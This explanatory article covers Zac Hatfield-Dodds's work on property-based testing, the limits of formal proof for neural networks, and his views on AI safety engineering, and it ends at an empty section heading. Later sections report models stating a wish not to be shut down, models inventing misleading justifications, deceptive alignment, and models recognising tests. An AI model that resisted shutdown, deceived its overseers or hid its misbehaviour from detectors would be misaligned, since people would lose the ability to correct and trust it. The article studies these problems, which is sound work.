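# Zac Hatfield-Dodds on testing, proof and safety engineering for AI

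## Background: a software tester who moved to AI safety

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is an Australian software engineer and researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He is the lead developer of Hypothesis, a free library for testing programs written in Python. Since 2021 he has drawn on that experience in mostly short forum posts and talks about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. He has argued that mathematical proof can do less for the field than some advocates of proof hope. He speaks for himself in these pieces, not for Anthropic.

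Before joining Anthropic, Hatfield-Dodds worked at the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute in Australia. On his homepage he describes the problem there as how to safely scale up machines that sense, learn and communicate, in places as different as cars, hospitals and elections. He was there by the time he gave the talk *Sufficiently Advanced Testing* (2019) at a Python conference. He had also started a PhD in computer science. In a 2021 forum post he wrote that he was halfway through it, working on software testing and verification, before he joined Anthropic. The conference page for his 2023 talk *Is my Large Language Model a Strange Loop?* lists him as Anthropic's Assurance Team Lead, with his dissertation still unfinished. By December 2025 his homepage listed him as a member of technical staff and didn't mention a team.

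Hatfield-Dodds has discussed only briefly how much of his testing background carries over to AI. In a 2023 podcast interview, SE Radio's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds on Property-Based Testing in Python*, he said that a tester's ways of thinking help in exploring how advanced AI systems behave and in making sure they behave well "in all or almost all cases". He also thought software engineers sometimes fixate on bugs. A bug in an airplane's navigation system matters far more than one in a marketing website, and he wanted engineers to consider their work's effect on society before correctness for its own sake.

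### Unit tests, property-based tests and proofs

Suppose a programmer writes a function that computes the mean of a list by adding up the numbers and dividing by how many there are. The ordinary way to check it is a unit test, in which the programmer picks an input, works out the right answer by hand, and has the computer compare it with the function's output. The mean of [1, 2, 3], for example, should be 2. Passing this test shows only that the function works on [1, 2, 3]. Hatfield-Dodds told SE Radio that nearly every good set of tests includes some unit tests, but that they are tedious to write and that a programmer who didn't think of an odd case while writing the function will probably not think of it while writing the test.

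In property-based testing the programmer states a property, something that should hold for every valid input, and the computer generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. For the mean, a reasonable property is that the result lies between the smallest and largest numbers in the list. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) gives the general form (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI that Claude is):

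for every x in X, if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))

Here X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) picks out the valid ones, f is the function and P is the property. For the mean, x is a list, and pre(x) requires that it contain at least one number and no infinities. X is almost always too large to go through one by one, so the test tries a sample. A single input that breaks the property, called a counterexample, is enough to show that the general claim is false.

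Formal verification aims at the whole of X by proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a specification, which is a precise description of what the system should do. A specification usually has to rule out more than a property does. For example, a function that returns the smallest element of a list, or the median, always satisfies the "between smallest and largest" property. A specification of the mean would have to exclude both functions, perhaps by requiring the result to be the closest number to the true average that the computer can represent.

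In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds arranges these ideas in descending order, from properties to the specification, the implementation (the code itself) and finally reality. Each step down leaves a gap that someone has to justify. Hypothesis checks properties directly against the implementation, so its users never write a full specification. The same property can also be the starting point for a proof. *FVSpec* (2026) translates Hypothesis tests from 497 code repositories into statements to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The translation needs only a test's source code, so it can include programs that would be awkward to run.

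### How Hypothesis searches for a failure

David MacIver originally wrote Hypothesis, as he recalls on the blog of the testing company Antithesis, and Hatfield-Dodds now leads its development. A user writes a test function that should succeed on any valid input, then describes the valid inputs with "strategies", such as whole numbers from 0 to 100 or lists of text. Hypothesis generates inputs using a random number generator and many heuristics that favor inputs likely to cause trouble, such as the empty list, and runs the test function on each. If an input causes an error, Hypothesis shrinks it by deleting parts and making its numbers smaller, keeping any change after which the test still fails. When it can shrink the input no further, it reports what is left. This may not be the smallest possible counterexample, but a programmer can usually read it. Hypothesis also saves the failure and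 replays it first on the next run, so a programmer can quickly check whether a fix worked.

The mean is a good worked example, taken from MacIver's 2016 Hypothesis article *Calculating the mean of a list of numbers*. The obvious function, sum divided by length, returns 2 for [1, 2, 3]. But for a list containing 10^308 twice, it returns infinity instead of 10^308.

The cause is the way computers store numbers. A floating-point number approximates a real number with limited precision, and in the usual 64-bit format the largest finite one is about 1.8 × 10^308. The sum in this example is 2 × 10^308, so it overflows to infinity, and half of infinity is still infinity. Numbers very close to zero lose digits or become zero, which is called underflow. Between these extremes, most results need rounding.

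An obvious fix is to divide each number by the length of the list before adding. This prevents the overflow, but Hypothesis then finds a different counterexample, a list of three copies of a number near 1.39 × 10^-309. Dividing by three rounds each copy slightly, so the total is smaller than the original number by a few parts in 10^15, and the property fails again.

A proof would have gone wrong here. Every number in a list of length n is at least the minimum and at most the maximum, so the sum lies between n times the minimum and n times the maximum, and dividing by n gives the property. That argument is valid for real numbers, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that modelled floating-point numbers accurately could not have proved the theorem, because it is false for the naive function.

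When MacIver ran the test on NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, its mean also returned infinity. Python's statistics module crashed. On the bug tracker, steven.daprano (2015) confirmed the crash but needed three large values to trigger it, not two, and the module's developers later fixed the bug. Few programmers care about numbers that strange, and MacIver wrote that telling them about such bugs brings "neither bug fixes nor friends". He eventually stopped using the example in demonstrations.

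### What a passed search establishes

By default Hypothesis tries 100 inputs. If none fails, the programmer knows only that those 100 didn't fail. The chance that a run misses a bug depends on how rare the bug is. If a bug affects one in a hundred of the inputs the library generates, the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, assuming for simplicity that the draws are independent. For a bug that affects one input in ten thousand, the chance is 99 percent. Hypothesis's heuristics improve the odds of catching familiar edge cases, but they help less with a bug that appears only when several unusual conditions coincide.

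Hatfield-Dodds acknowledges this in the abstract of a 2024 tutorial for scientists, where he compares the search to Karl Popper's idea of science as attempted falsification. If the attempt to find a counterexample fails, he writes, "your code is (probably) OK". His experience supports the "probably". He told SE Radio that HypoFuzz, an extension that runs the same tests for hours and steers towards inputs that reach new parts of the code, regularly found failures in tests that had been passing for months or even years. Before the release of Python 3.9, he also tested its new parser, the component that reads source code, on randomly generated programs and found a crash serious enough to block the release. The developers fixed it, but he found another crash when he tested again after the release.

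### How many people use it

The best available usage figure comes from JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results*, in which 4 percent of respondents used Hypothesis and 53 percent used pytest, the most popular Python testing tool. The survey drew on more than 30,000 responses from October and November 2024, and more than a third of respondents used no testing framework. In his October 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds put the number of Hypothesis users at "something like a million developers", which would match the survey if there were about 25 million Python developers in the world. The project's usage page, in a copy from February 2026, lists over 4 million downloads a week, but automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the count is a poor measure of how many people use it. The page also lists PyTorch and JAX, two libraries that researchers use to build neural networks, among the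 projects that test with Hypothesis. In April 2026 the maintainers released the Hypothesis Corpus, with 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories, and called Hypothesis the most widely used property-based testing library in the world. That can be true even if only 4 percent of Python developers use it, because only a minority of developers use property-based testing.

One reason is that people struggle to think of properties. Hatfield-Dodds usually tells beginners to start with a round trip (save some data, load it again, and check that nothing changed) or to check that valid input never crashes the program. In 2019 he wrote the Ghostwriter, a tool that uses hand-written rules to draft tests from clues such as function names. Language models could do the same job better.

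### Handing the search for properties to an AI agent

Hatfield-Dodds and three co-authors tried this on a large scale in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025). Their agent was a written set of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude read files and run commands. The agent read a piece of Python code and its documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, the agent had to consider whether the code or the test was at fault before writing a bug report. Its instructions limited it to testing properties stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code used it.

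They ran the agent, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the model, on 100 packages: 15 from Python's standard library, 15 well-known third-party packages, and 70 drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. These contained 933 modules, and the agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of them then judged a sample of 50 reports and found that 56 percent described valid bugs and 32 percent described bugs that were both valid and worth reporting to a package's maintainers. Among the 21 reports that got full marks from an automated scoring scheme, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

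The 56 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 50 reports, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 42 to 70 percent. The sample also came from the top 80 percent of reports by an earlier automated score, so the rate across all 984 is probably lower. The two judges often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion. The paper's estimate of $9.93 per valid bug has the same problems. At the 32 percent rate, a bug worth reporting would cost about $17, which still looks cheap.

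Some of the bugs were real and in important code. A floating-point rounding problem sometimes made NumPy's generator for the Wald distribution produce negative numbers, which it should never do. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues note in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, their account for a wider audience, that the agent found this bug but proposed the wrong fix. They traced the cause and wrote a repair that NumPy accepted. They reported five bugs in all, and maintainers had merged three of their patches by the time of the paper.

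One of the five was not a bug. The agent had wrongly assumed that a function for computing the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. For some years it returned another day, and the maintainers explained that this was intentional, a result of differences between the Julian and modern calendars. For a later round of testing, the researchers paid three experts to review high-severity reports, who spent about an hour on each bug, and dropped any report that left one of the experts unsure.

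An agent that takes properties from code can also miss bugs. If a program follows the wrong rule consistently, the properties will contain the same mistake and the tests will pass. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, compared an adapted version of the 2025 method with an agent that had to write down properties from a product's requirements before it could look at the code. They tested both on 25 applications built by AI agents. Together, the two methods found 169 distinct candidate bugs. Of these, 70 came from both, 56 only from the agent that started with the requirements, and 43 only from the one that worked from code. An AI reviewer did most of the judging, and the two agents' instructions differed in other ways too, so the exact split is less informative than the kinds of bug each method found. Working from code mostly exposed crashes on malformed or extreme input,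 while starting from the requirements exposed more wrong calculations and records that changed state when they shouldn't have.

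## The 2021 prize for a proof about a small image classifier

In November 2021 a long chat transcript titled "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions" appeared on the forum LessWrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his pessimism about AI, said the field was "waiting on a miracle" if it hoped to make AGI safe. In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he was "less convinced than Eliezer" about theorem-proving as a route to safety. He saw so many separate fatal objections that he didn't know how to organize them, so he instead offered $1,000 to anyone who could solve a problem he considered far easier.

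The problem concerned EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks from Google, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Given an image, the network assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. Take an EfficientNet that classifies at least 99 percent of the digits correctly, and two images that differ only in the least significant bit of one pixel, which is one step of brightness out of 255. How far apart can the network's probabilities for the two images be? In symbols, entrants had to find

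max |p_c(x) − p_c(x′)|

over every such pair of images x and x′ and every digit c, where p_c is the probability that the network gives to c. They had to prove the answer before 2023.

Entrants could train their own network or set its weights by hand, as long as it used a standard EfficientNet architecture and reached the required accuracy. The proof could not include running the model or doing an equivalent computation. Entrants could not have tested every possible image anyway, because there are 256^784 of them, or about 10^1888.

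Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would manage this by 2025. He offered a second bet that nobody would produce, by 2040, even a loosely equivalent proof for a model in the class of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020. He called this "a very bold claim" and reasoned that proving "even trivial global bounds" on large learned models, meaning bounds that hold for every input, would remain infeasible.

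The question is a toy, but its specification fits in a sentence and nobody could dispute what it means, which isn't true of "never harm anyone". Any remaining difficulty therefore comes from the proof itself.

### An answer that throws away most of the image

Maxwell, a LessWrong user, replied that the proof might be easy. He proposed setting the first layer by hand so that it turned every pixel fully black or fully white. The later layers would then never receive the last bit.

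The trick relies on rounding near 2^-149, the smallest positive number in the 32-bit floating-point format. A result below half of that rounds to zero, and a result between half and all of it rounds up to 2^-149. If the software first scales brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, as image software commonly does, and the first layer multiplies each pixel by 2^-149, a brightness of 127 becomes 127/255 × 2^-149. This is slightly less than half of 2^-149, so it rounds to zero. A brightness of 128 comes out slightly above half and rounds up.

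The next step is batch normalization, which ordinarily brings a layer's outputs into a convenient range by dividing by one number and multiplying by another. Maxwell set the divisor to 2^-49 and the multiplier to 2^100, which turns 2^-149 into exactly 1 and leaves zero unchanged.

| Brightness | Scaled to 0–1 | Times 2^-149, rounded | Divided by 2^-49 | Times 2^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 0.494 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
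| 127 | 0.498 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.502 | 2^-149 | 2^-100 | 1 |
| 129 | 0.506 | 2^-149 | 2^-100 | 1 |

Flipping the last bit can swap 126 with 127, or 128 with 129, but not 127 with 128, which differ in all eight bits (01111111 and 10000000). So the two images are identical after the first stage, the network gives them the same probabilities, and the largest possible change is zero.

Maxwell's main stated assumptions were that enlarging the digits to the network's input size copies pixels without blending neighbors, and that the network still reaches 99 percent accuracy on black-and-white digits when its first layer does no useful work. Blending could put an enlarged pixel between two brightness levels, close enough to the threshold for a last-bit flip to push it across. He thought the network probably would reach that accuracy, because MNIST is so simple.

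The arithmetic also depends on two settings. Many processors have one called flush-to-zero, which replaces extremely small numbers with zero to save time. With it on, the 2^-149 weight would become zero and every image would turn blank. The change in probability would still be zero, but the network would classify images no better than chance. The other setting is the small constant, such as 10^-5 or 10^-3, that batch normalization usually adds to a variance before taking its square root. Maxwell's division by 2^-49 requires a variance of 2^-98, or about 3 × 10^-30, which is far smaller than the usual constant, so somebody would have to set the constant to zero.

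Libraries can also cause a problem by merging the division and the multiplication into a single factor, which they often do for speed. Here that factor would be 2^149. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is just under 2^128, so the factor would overflow to infinity, and a black pixel would become zero times infinity, which the computer records as "not a number". Maxwell had checked in NumPy that his steps gave exact zeros and ones, which is good evidence for the rounding but doesn't establish how a full EfficientNet would behave.

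Hatfield-Dodds accepted the assumptions as fair and said he would happily pay if the plan worked. But he found it "pretty strongly disanalogous to any kind of safety proof we care about", and noted that it gave no help in reasoning about a sensitivity above zero. He was right, because the proof doesn't use anything the network has learned and would still hold if every later weight were random. A safety argument has to cover how a system responds to differences that do reach it.

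Maxwell agreed, and said he had looked for a better proof and failed. Calculus gives the effect of an infinitely small change, but flipping a bit makes a change of finite size. EfficientNets also use a curved function called swish between layers, so one can't break the network into straight-line pieces to analyze separately. His other idea was to train a network very hard on two images that differ in one pixel, until it assigned 100 percent probability to a different digit for each. The answer would then be 1, the largest change possible. This too relies on limited precision, because the network's last step, softmax, turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, which never reach zero in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, a digit whose score trails the leader's by more than about 104 gets a probability of exactly zero.

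Hatfield-Dodds reminded him that an experimental demonstration wouldn't be enough. That rule is a serious problem for the second idea, because the obvious way to show that the two images get opposite answers is to run the network on them.

### Whether rounding matters

Another commenter thought that a bound, at least, was easy to get, because image networks are Lipschitz. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that

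|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. K limits how much the function can magnify a difference. Each layer of a network has its own limit, which one can work out from its weights, and multiplying the limits together gives a K for the whole network without running it.

Buck Shlegeris, who helps run the AI safety organization Redwood Research, asked whether only the exact maximum would count. Hatfield-Dodds offered half the prize for a non-trivial bound. A bound of 1 is trivial because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. One step of brightness is 1/255 on the 0–1 scale, so, ignoring the enlargement of the image, K must be below 255 to give a non-trivial bound. If a network has 50 layers and each can magnify a difference by a factor of at most 1.1, K is about 117 and no probability can change by more than 0.46. If each layer can double a difference, K is about 10^15 and the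 theorem gives a trivial bound of roughly four trillion. An entrant could keep K down by training a network with small weights, though that might reduce accuracy.

Hatfield-Dodds said he would pay the full prize for a checkable proof of this kind on the real architecture, but noted that the network uses floating-point numbers. The commenter doubted that this mattered much, especially if the bound could be a little loose. Hatfield-Dodds called this a crux of their disagreement. He wrote that lost precision, underflow, overflow and "not a number" results cause problems in training models and occasionally in how they behave in use. By analogy, he said, an AGI could be safe in its ideal mathematical form and still doom us when somebody runs it.

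Both had a point. In normal operation a single 32-bit calculation is off by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, so a proof could add a generous allowance for rounding and still give a useful bound. But the allowance is valid only if nothing overflows or underflows, which has to be proved separately. Maxwell's network is an extreme case because its binarization depends entirely on rounding. In real arithmetic, multiplying by 2^-149, dividing by 2^-49 and multiplying by 2^100 returns every pixel unchanged, so his proof fails completely. The naive mean function that Hypothesis broke has the opposite problem, since its theorem is true in real arithmetic but not for the program.

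Somebody also suggested a published method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of numerical optimization. After a quick skim, Hatfield-Dodds thought it failed both because it was equivalent to executing the model and because it reasoned about real numbers. He called it a nice approach but doubted its bounds would stay tight on much larger networks. His ban on "equivalent computations" was never very precise, and a broad reading could exclude a lot of mechanical analysis of a network's weights.

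### Attacks from outside the proof

Hatfield-Dodds thought that even a successful proof "wouldn't actually help", because "a theorem is about the inside of your proof system". His examples came from computer security. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring rows. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stored there. Spectre exploits the way processors run instructions early, based on a guess. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain that affect timing, and an attacker can use them to recover secrets. A model that includes the results of instructions but not their timing cannot represent this attack.

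One such fault can break Maxwell's construction. A computer stores the weight 2^-149 as 31 zeros followed by a one. If a memory fault flips that last bit, the weight becomes zero and part of the image disappears. If it flips the second bit from the left, the weight becomes about 2, and batch normalization then sends every pixel that isn't completely black to infinity. In either case the theorem is still true, but it no longer describes the network in memory.

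Hatfield-Dodds's second example was a problem that better hardware would not fix: "Recognising the people in a huge collection of atoms is outside your proof system." Proving that an AI will never injure anybody requires a mathematical account of what a person is. He also claimed that no proof system could model the computation inside GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, and that even if one could, its bounds would run from minus infinity to infinity.

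This is a strong argument against relying on proof alone, but a weaker argument that proof wouldn't help. A proof that rules out every fault except the physical ones still rules out a lot. Engineers can also add memory errors to the formal model, though somebody has to think of the attack first.

### The straw man reply and the restated crux

One commenter accused Hatfield-Dodds of attacking a straw man, saying nobody planned to prove theorems with a specific dataset in them. The aim was a theory built on assumptions about the world, such as simple fundamental laws and limits on computation, and about people, such as approximate rationality. Such a theory could explain, for example, why small changes to its input can fool a network. Most of its results would be qualitative, and experiments could put numbers on some of them. The theory would be only as good as its assumptions, but the commenter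 thought it far better than guesswork. Once people could state the right theorem, an AI might be able to prove it.

Hatfield-Dodds apologized, saying he hadn't meant his comment to cover every use of theorem-proving. He agreed that formal specification was valuable and a big advance over informal argument. But he still considered it doomed to plan on proving "corrigibility properties" (a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down) about a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He also held that safety proofs about simpler approximations couldn't give reliable guarantees about large models with complex emergent behavior. His main reason was the difficulty of formalizing realistic assumptions, such as human biases. Lesser reasons were that proofs about very large models were far beyond the state of the art and that even verified systems have bugs, though fewer.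 He thought being able to state theorems about AGI was "absolutely necessary for success" but not close to sufficient.

This position is much more moderate than the one he opened with, and it makes the prize less relevant to the disagreement. The prize tested whether anyone could prove something about a network. He now treated that as a smaller obstacle than formalizing human beings, a problem that even a clean solution would have left unsolved.

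Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, told Hatfield-Dodds that they differed more in degree than in kind. She expected people to design architectures that make proofs easier, and thought some qualitative properties would hold for whole classes of architecture, including those built purely for capability. She also thought that humans belong to a class of agents with a simple description, so a theory wouldn't need a detailed model of their biases. If she is right about humans, his main objection is much weaker, but they didn't settle the question in the thread. Her sequence for success left a large role for the kind of work Hatfield-Dodds does. It went from theory to models that combine theory with experiment, then to engineering that tracks where the models depart from reality, and finally to many kinds of testing, including formal verification.

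In his original comment, Hatfield-Dodds hoped that testing tools that find counterexamples automatically might, in the long term, nudge machine learning towards systems that people can specify, though he wouldn't be comfortable relying on that. In another thread, about careers in formal verification, he suggested writing safety properties as code even without proofs, partly because doing so clears up confusion. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "we just don't get such clean safety properties". Shah was more enthusiastic about having a model learn the properties and testing against those, accepting that the model would get some of them wrong. His objection applies as much to property-based testing as to proof, because both require somebody to write the property down first.

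### What came of it, and what verifiers can prove now

No public record shows that Hatfield-Dodds paid the prize or that anybody took either bet. Maxwell promised to implement the binarization when he had free time and to send the code, but his public comments on LessWrong include no later report. The prize deadline and the date of the first bet have both passed. The lack of a recorded payout is weak evidence of how hard the problem was, because the inventor of the most promising solution and the judge both considered it uninformative, and $1,000 is not much pay for building it properly.

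Most proofs about neural networks cover one input at a time. A typical certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size to a particular image will alter the network's answer. Verification tools can produce such certificates for image classifiers with millions of weights, about the size of the smallest EfficientNet. Another method, randomized smoothing, runs the network on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. It works on networks with tens of millions of weights, but its guarantee is statistical, and it depends on running the network, which the prize rules forbade.

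Hatfield-Dodds asked about every image at once, which calls for a global bound. Existing global Lipschitz bounds take little compute to use once computed, but they are often very loose, and training a network to have a small one tends to make it less accurate. Researchers are still trying to fix this by changing the architecture, for example by replacing the functions between layers. Most work on both single images and global bounds treats the network's arithmetic as exact, so his floating-point objection still applies to it.

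A recent contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, gives a sense of how hard it is to predict a network's behavior from its weights. As jamesrahenry explains on a personal blog, entrants receive a network with 32 layers of 256 neurons and about two million random weights. They must estimate the average output of each final neuron on random noise, with too little computing power to measure it by running the network many times. ARC raised the depth from 8 layers to 32 because its own algorithms performed poorly on deeper networks. Entrants only have to estimate averages well, which is much less demanding than proving something about the worst case.

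GPT-3 has more than 80,000 times as many weights, so the 2040 bet looks good for Hatfield-Dodds, though it has 13 years left to run. Better theorem-provers might not be enough to beat it, because changing one word of a prompt, such as adding or removing "not", can legitimately reverse a language model's answer. The true worst-case change in a probability is then probably close to 1, and a bound of 1 needs no proof because a probability can never change by more than that.

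## The 2023 essay: test during training, keep several safeguards, stop without a case for safety

After the 2021 prize, which was about the limits of proof, Hatfield-Dodds said more about what he would do instead in *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, an essay he posted in January 2023. AI models were improving fast, safety research had no comparable successes, and many people in the field were gloomy. He shared their worry but saw no use in despair. He wrote that he would have finished his PhD before joining Anthropic if he had been any less concerned about extinction.

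Most of the essay lists reasons for hope. Its engineering advice is scattered, sometimes in parentheses, so it amounts to a few working habits rather than a worked-out method.

### Testing a model before it is finished

Hatfield-Dodds wanted developers to test a large model while they were still training it, using the copies, called checkpoints, that they save along the way. He thought the results were "quite precisely predictable from scaling laws", which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. If that is right, a developer can forecast a checkpoint's score in advance and treat any score far from the forecast as a warning.

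He also wanted tests to cover more than the answers a model happens to give. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, then picks one partly at random. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saying "yes" to a dangerous request, a hundred sampled answers would almost certainly miss this, as Hypothesis would miss an equally rare bug. A tester who reads the probability directly would see it. This works less well for a long harmful plan, which a model could word in many ways, each improbable.

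Testers can also use interpretability techniques, which examine a network's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing. Hatfield-Dodds would allow any such technique on the condition of "never training against them". He didn't explain the condition, but the usual reason is that if developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the model may stop deceiving or may only stop showing the signs, and developers can't use the detector to tell which. He wanted interpretability to be an independent check that might offer a second chance if other methods fail, and a detector kept out of training can still serve as one.

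Hatfield-Dodds split his 2023 Strange Loop talk into the same two halves, looking at language models first from the inside and then through their behavior. He described the models as software "evolved instead of written". According to notes by Kunal, who attended, one plot showed that models stated a desire not to be shut down, and did so more coherently after more reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

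Anthropic also practiced on weaker systems, regularly training the safest model it could and then studying how it failed. For example, when users questioned inconsistent answers, models invented one misleading justification after another. Hatfield-Dodds suspected that human supervisors had challenged the models only briefly during training, so the models learned to justify or adjust a claim once, and repeated this to the point of absurdity when pressed harder. He hoped that whoever builds the first AGI would have plenty of this experience, along with "an appreciation that this time is likely to be different".

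### The stopping rule

His rule for training was to "just stop training unless you have a strong positive case for safety". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a test that finds nothing wrong isn't enough to meet it. He would aim to stop before he had any concrete reason to think a model was dangerous, but he also valued defense in depth, meaning several independent safeguards, to protect against his own mistakes.

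Using several safeguards helps much more if they are independent. If three safeguards each miss one disaster in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three miss only one in a thousand. If every miss comes from a weakness they share, they still miss one in ten together, so the second and third add no protection.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a schedule for testing models during training. When a forum user cited a colleague's description of the schedule, Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that it was public, on page 12 of the policy. Anthropic would test for the next level of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", even in the middle of training. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model that ended with 20 times the effective compute of the last one tested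 would therefore be tested at 4 and 16 times that amount. Anthropic would also test every three months, because further training and new tools can make a finished model more capable. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models.

However, there was no agreed way to make the "strong positive case". *Asks for Anthropic*, a 2024 forum post, requested safety cases, among other things. These are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this research area was less than a year old. Anthropic was hiring specialists, but there were no best practices for it to adopt. Adam Scholl, another commenter, thought the tests were too indirect. For example, testers might check whether a model can search files for passwords as a stand-in for whether it can copy itself and survive on its own. Scholl argued that both detecting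 threats and responding to them came down to "wildly subjective judgment calls".

The policy has changed a great deal since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, centers on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with rules for outside review. In its first *Risk Report*, Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months. The policy still requires pauses in some cases. In a 2026 comment, Hatfield-Dodds gave examples of what he would consider serious violations. They included breaking the pause commitments that apply when Anthropic is in the lead, and going ahead on the grounds that Anthropic adds little to the existing risk without approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint most of the board.

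This is a weaker stopping rule than the one in the essay, because it depends partly on what competitors do. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Critics answered that much of the public had understood it as a lasting promise. Hatfield-Dodds held that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions", and that following the previous version would not have led to good outcomes. Researchers at the think tank GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

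Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is much closer to a positive case for safety than anything that existed in 2023. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that, if it has, Anthropic's other safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This is defense in depth, but the second layer is modest. Anthropic also acknowledges that the argument could fail if models recognize tests more often than it believes, or if their capabilities change suddenly with scale, which would undermine the forecasts that Hatfield-Dodds relied on.

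### Hard problems with easy versions

Hatfield-Dodds accepted that there were strong theoretical arguments that alignment is difficult. But when a problem is very hard in theory, computer scientists have often found a version that is easy enough to be useful. One of his examples was the SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula is true for some values of its variables. A formula with 100 true-or-false variables has 2^100 possible combinations of values, about 10^30, and most computer scientists believe that no method can handle every such formula quickly. Yet solvers are fast on many of the formulas engineers write, because those formulas have a structure that the solver can exploit.

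He also mentioned a theorem that a database spread over several computers can't guarantee both consistent answers and constant availability when the network between them fails. Engineers accepted weaker guarantees, for instance by using data types that let each computer record changes separately and merge them later. Hatfield-Dodds expected hands-on work with language models to turn up similar shortcuts for alignment. Only a few labs had been able to do such work, and only for a few years. He thought the first very powerful system wouldn't have to be perfect as long as people could switch it off, fix it and try again.

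One weakness in the analogy is that users can tell when a solver has failed, because it runs out of time on a formula it can't handle, but a model with bad goals might give no such sign.

### How hopeful he was

Despite its title, the essay concludes only that high confidence in doom is unjustified. Hatfield-Dodds used "doom" to mean that AI would disempower all humans before the end of the century, which he thought would lead to extinction within decades. He gave a range for its likelihood because he couldn't construct a tighter estimate that he would endorse. He thought alignment might be as hard as inventing the steam engine, as hard as getting net energy from fusion, or harder.

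One reader asked him to list the truths he had left out because they didn't further hope. He denied having written the essay that way and called hope an attitude to the facts rather than a claim about them. He found a doom probability of about 0.1 less credible than one of about 0.9, and considered a 95 percent chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible. He reasoned that the probability of doom would be about 0.8 if nobody attempted alignment at all, though he hadn't thought hard about it. He gave an interval of 0 to 40 percent for the chance that interpretability tools would be good enough, in time, to avert an otherwise existential catastrophe.

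These numbers aren't quite consistent, since 0.9 is higher than his figure for a world that makes no effort. He gave them as quick answers in a comment thread, and said a careful account of his views would be a large project he probably wouldn't take on. Still, they show that he recommended interpretability as a check while thinking it would probably not be ready when most needed.

### Late problems and deceptive models

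Hatfield-Dodds had called his views similar to those of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is much more pessimistic. This surprised a commenter who knew Soares's writing. Soares thinks that experiments on today's models can't reveal the deadliest problems, because those appear only in far more capable systems, and that by then very little time is left to experiment.

Hatfield-Dodds largely agreed. He thought researchers might get two years of direct work on those problems if they were very lucky, and "days to seconds" if they weren't. He conceded that researchers still lacked a reliable way to shut models down, and that he perhaps shouldn't have called the two views similar. He still disagreed about the "sharp left turn", Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point spread to new areas while its good behavior does not. Soares compared this to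 human evolution. Hatfield-Dodds found the comparison uninformative because researchers have far more foresight than evolution had, and in his experience RLHF had spread helpfulness and harmlessness across subjects at least as well as it spread capabilities.

Another commenter thought the easy version of alignment rested on the false assumption that models won't be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing because that serves some other goal, which it pursues once it can do so safely. The commenter cited a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which larger models and models with more RLHF more often stated a wish to avoid being shut down.

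Hatfield-Dodds was a co-author of that paper. He agreed that models were on balance showing more worrying behavior as they grew, but he thought the commenter's summary confused what models say with what they do. For example, a model could explain in detail how to avoid a common security hole and then write code that contained it. He allowed that step-by-step reasoning could turn stated wishes into actions, but he was "confident that strong supervision of such intermediates is feasible". There is now some evidence on that prediction.

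### Three of his expectations against later evidence

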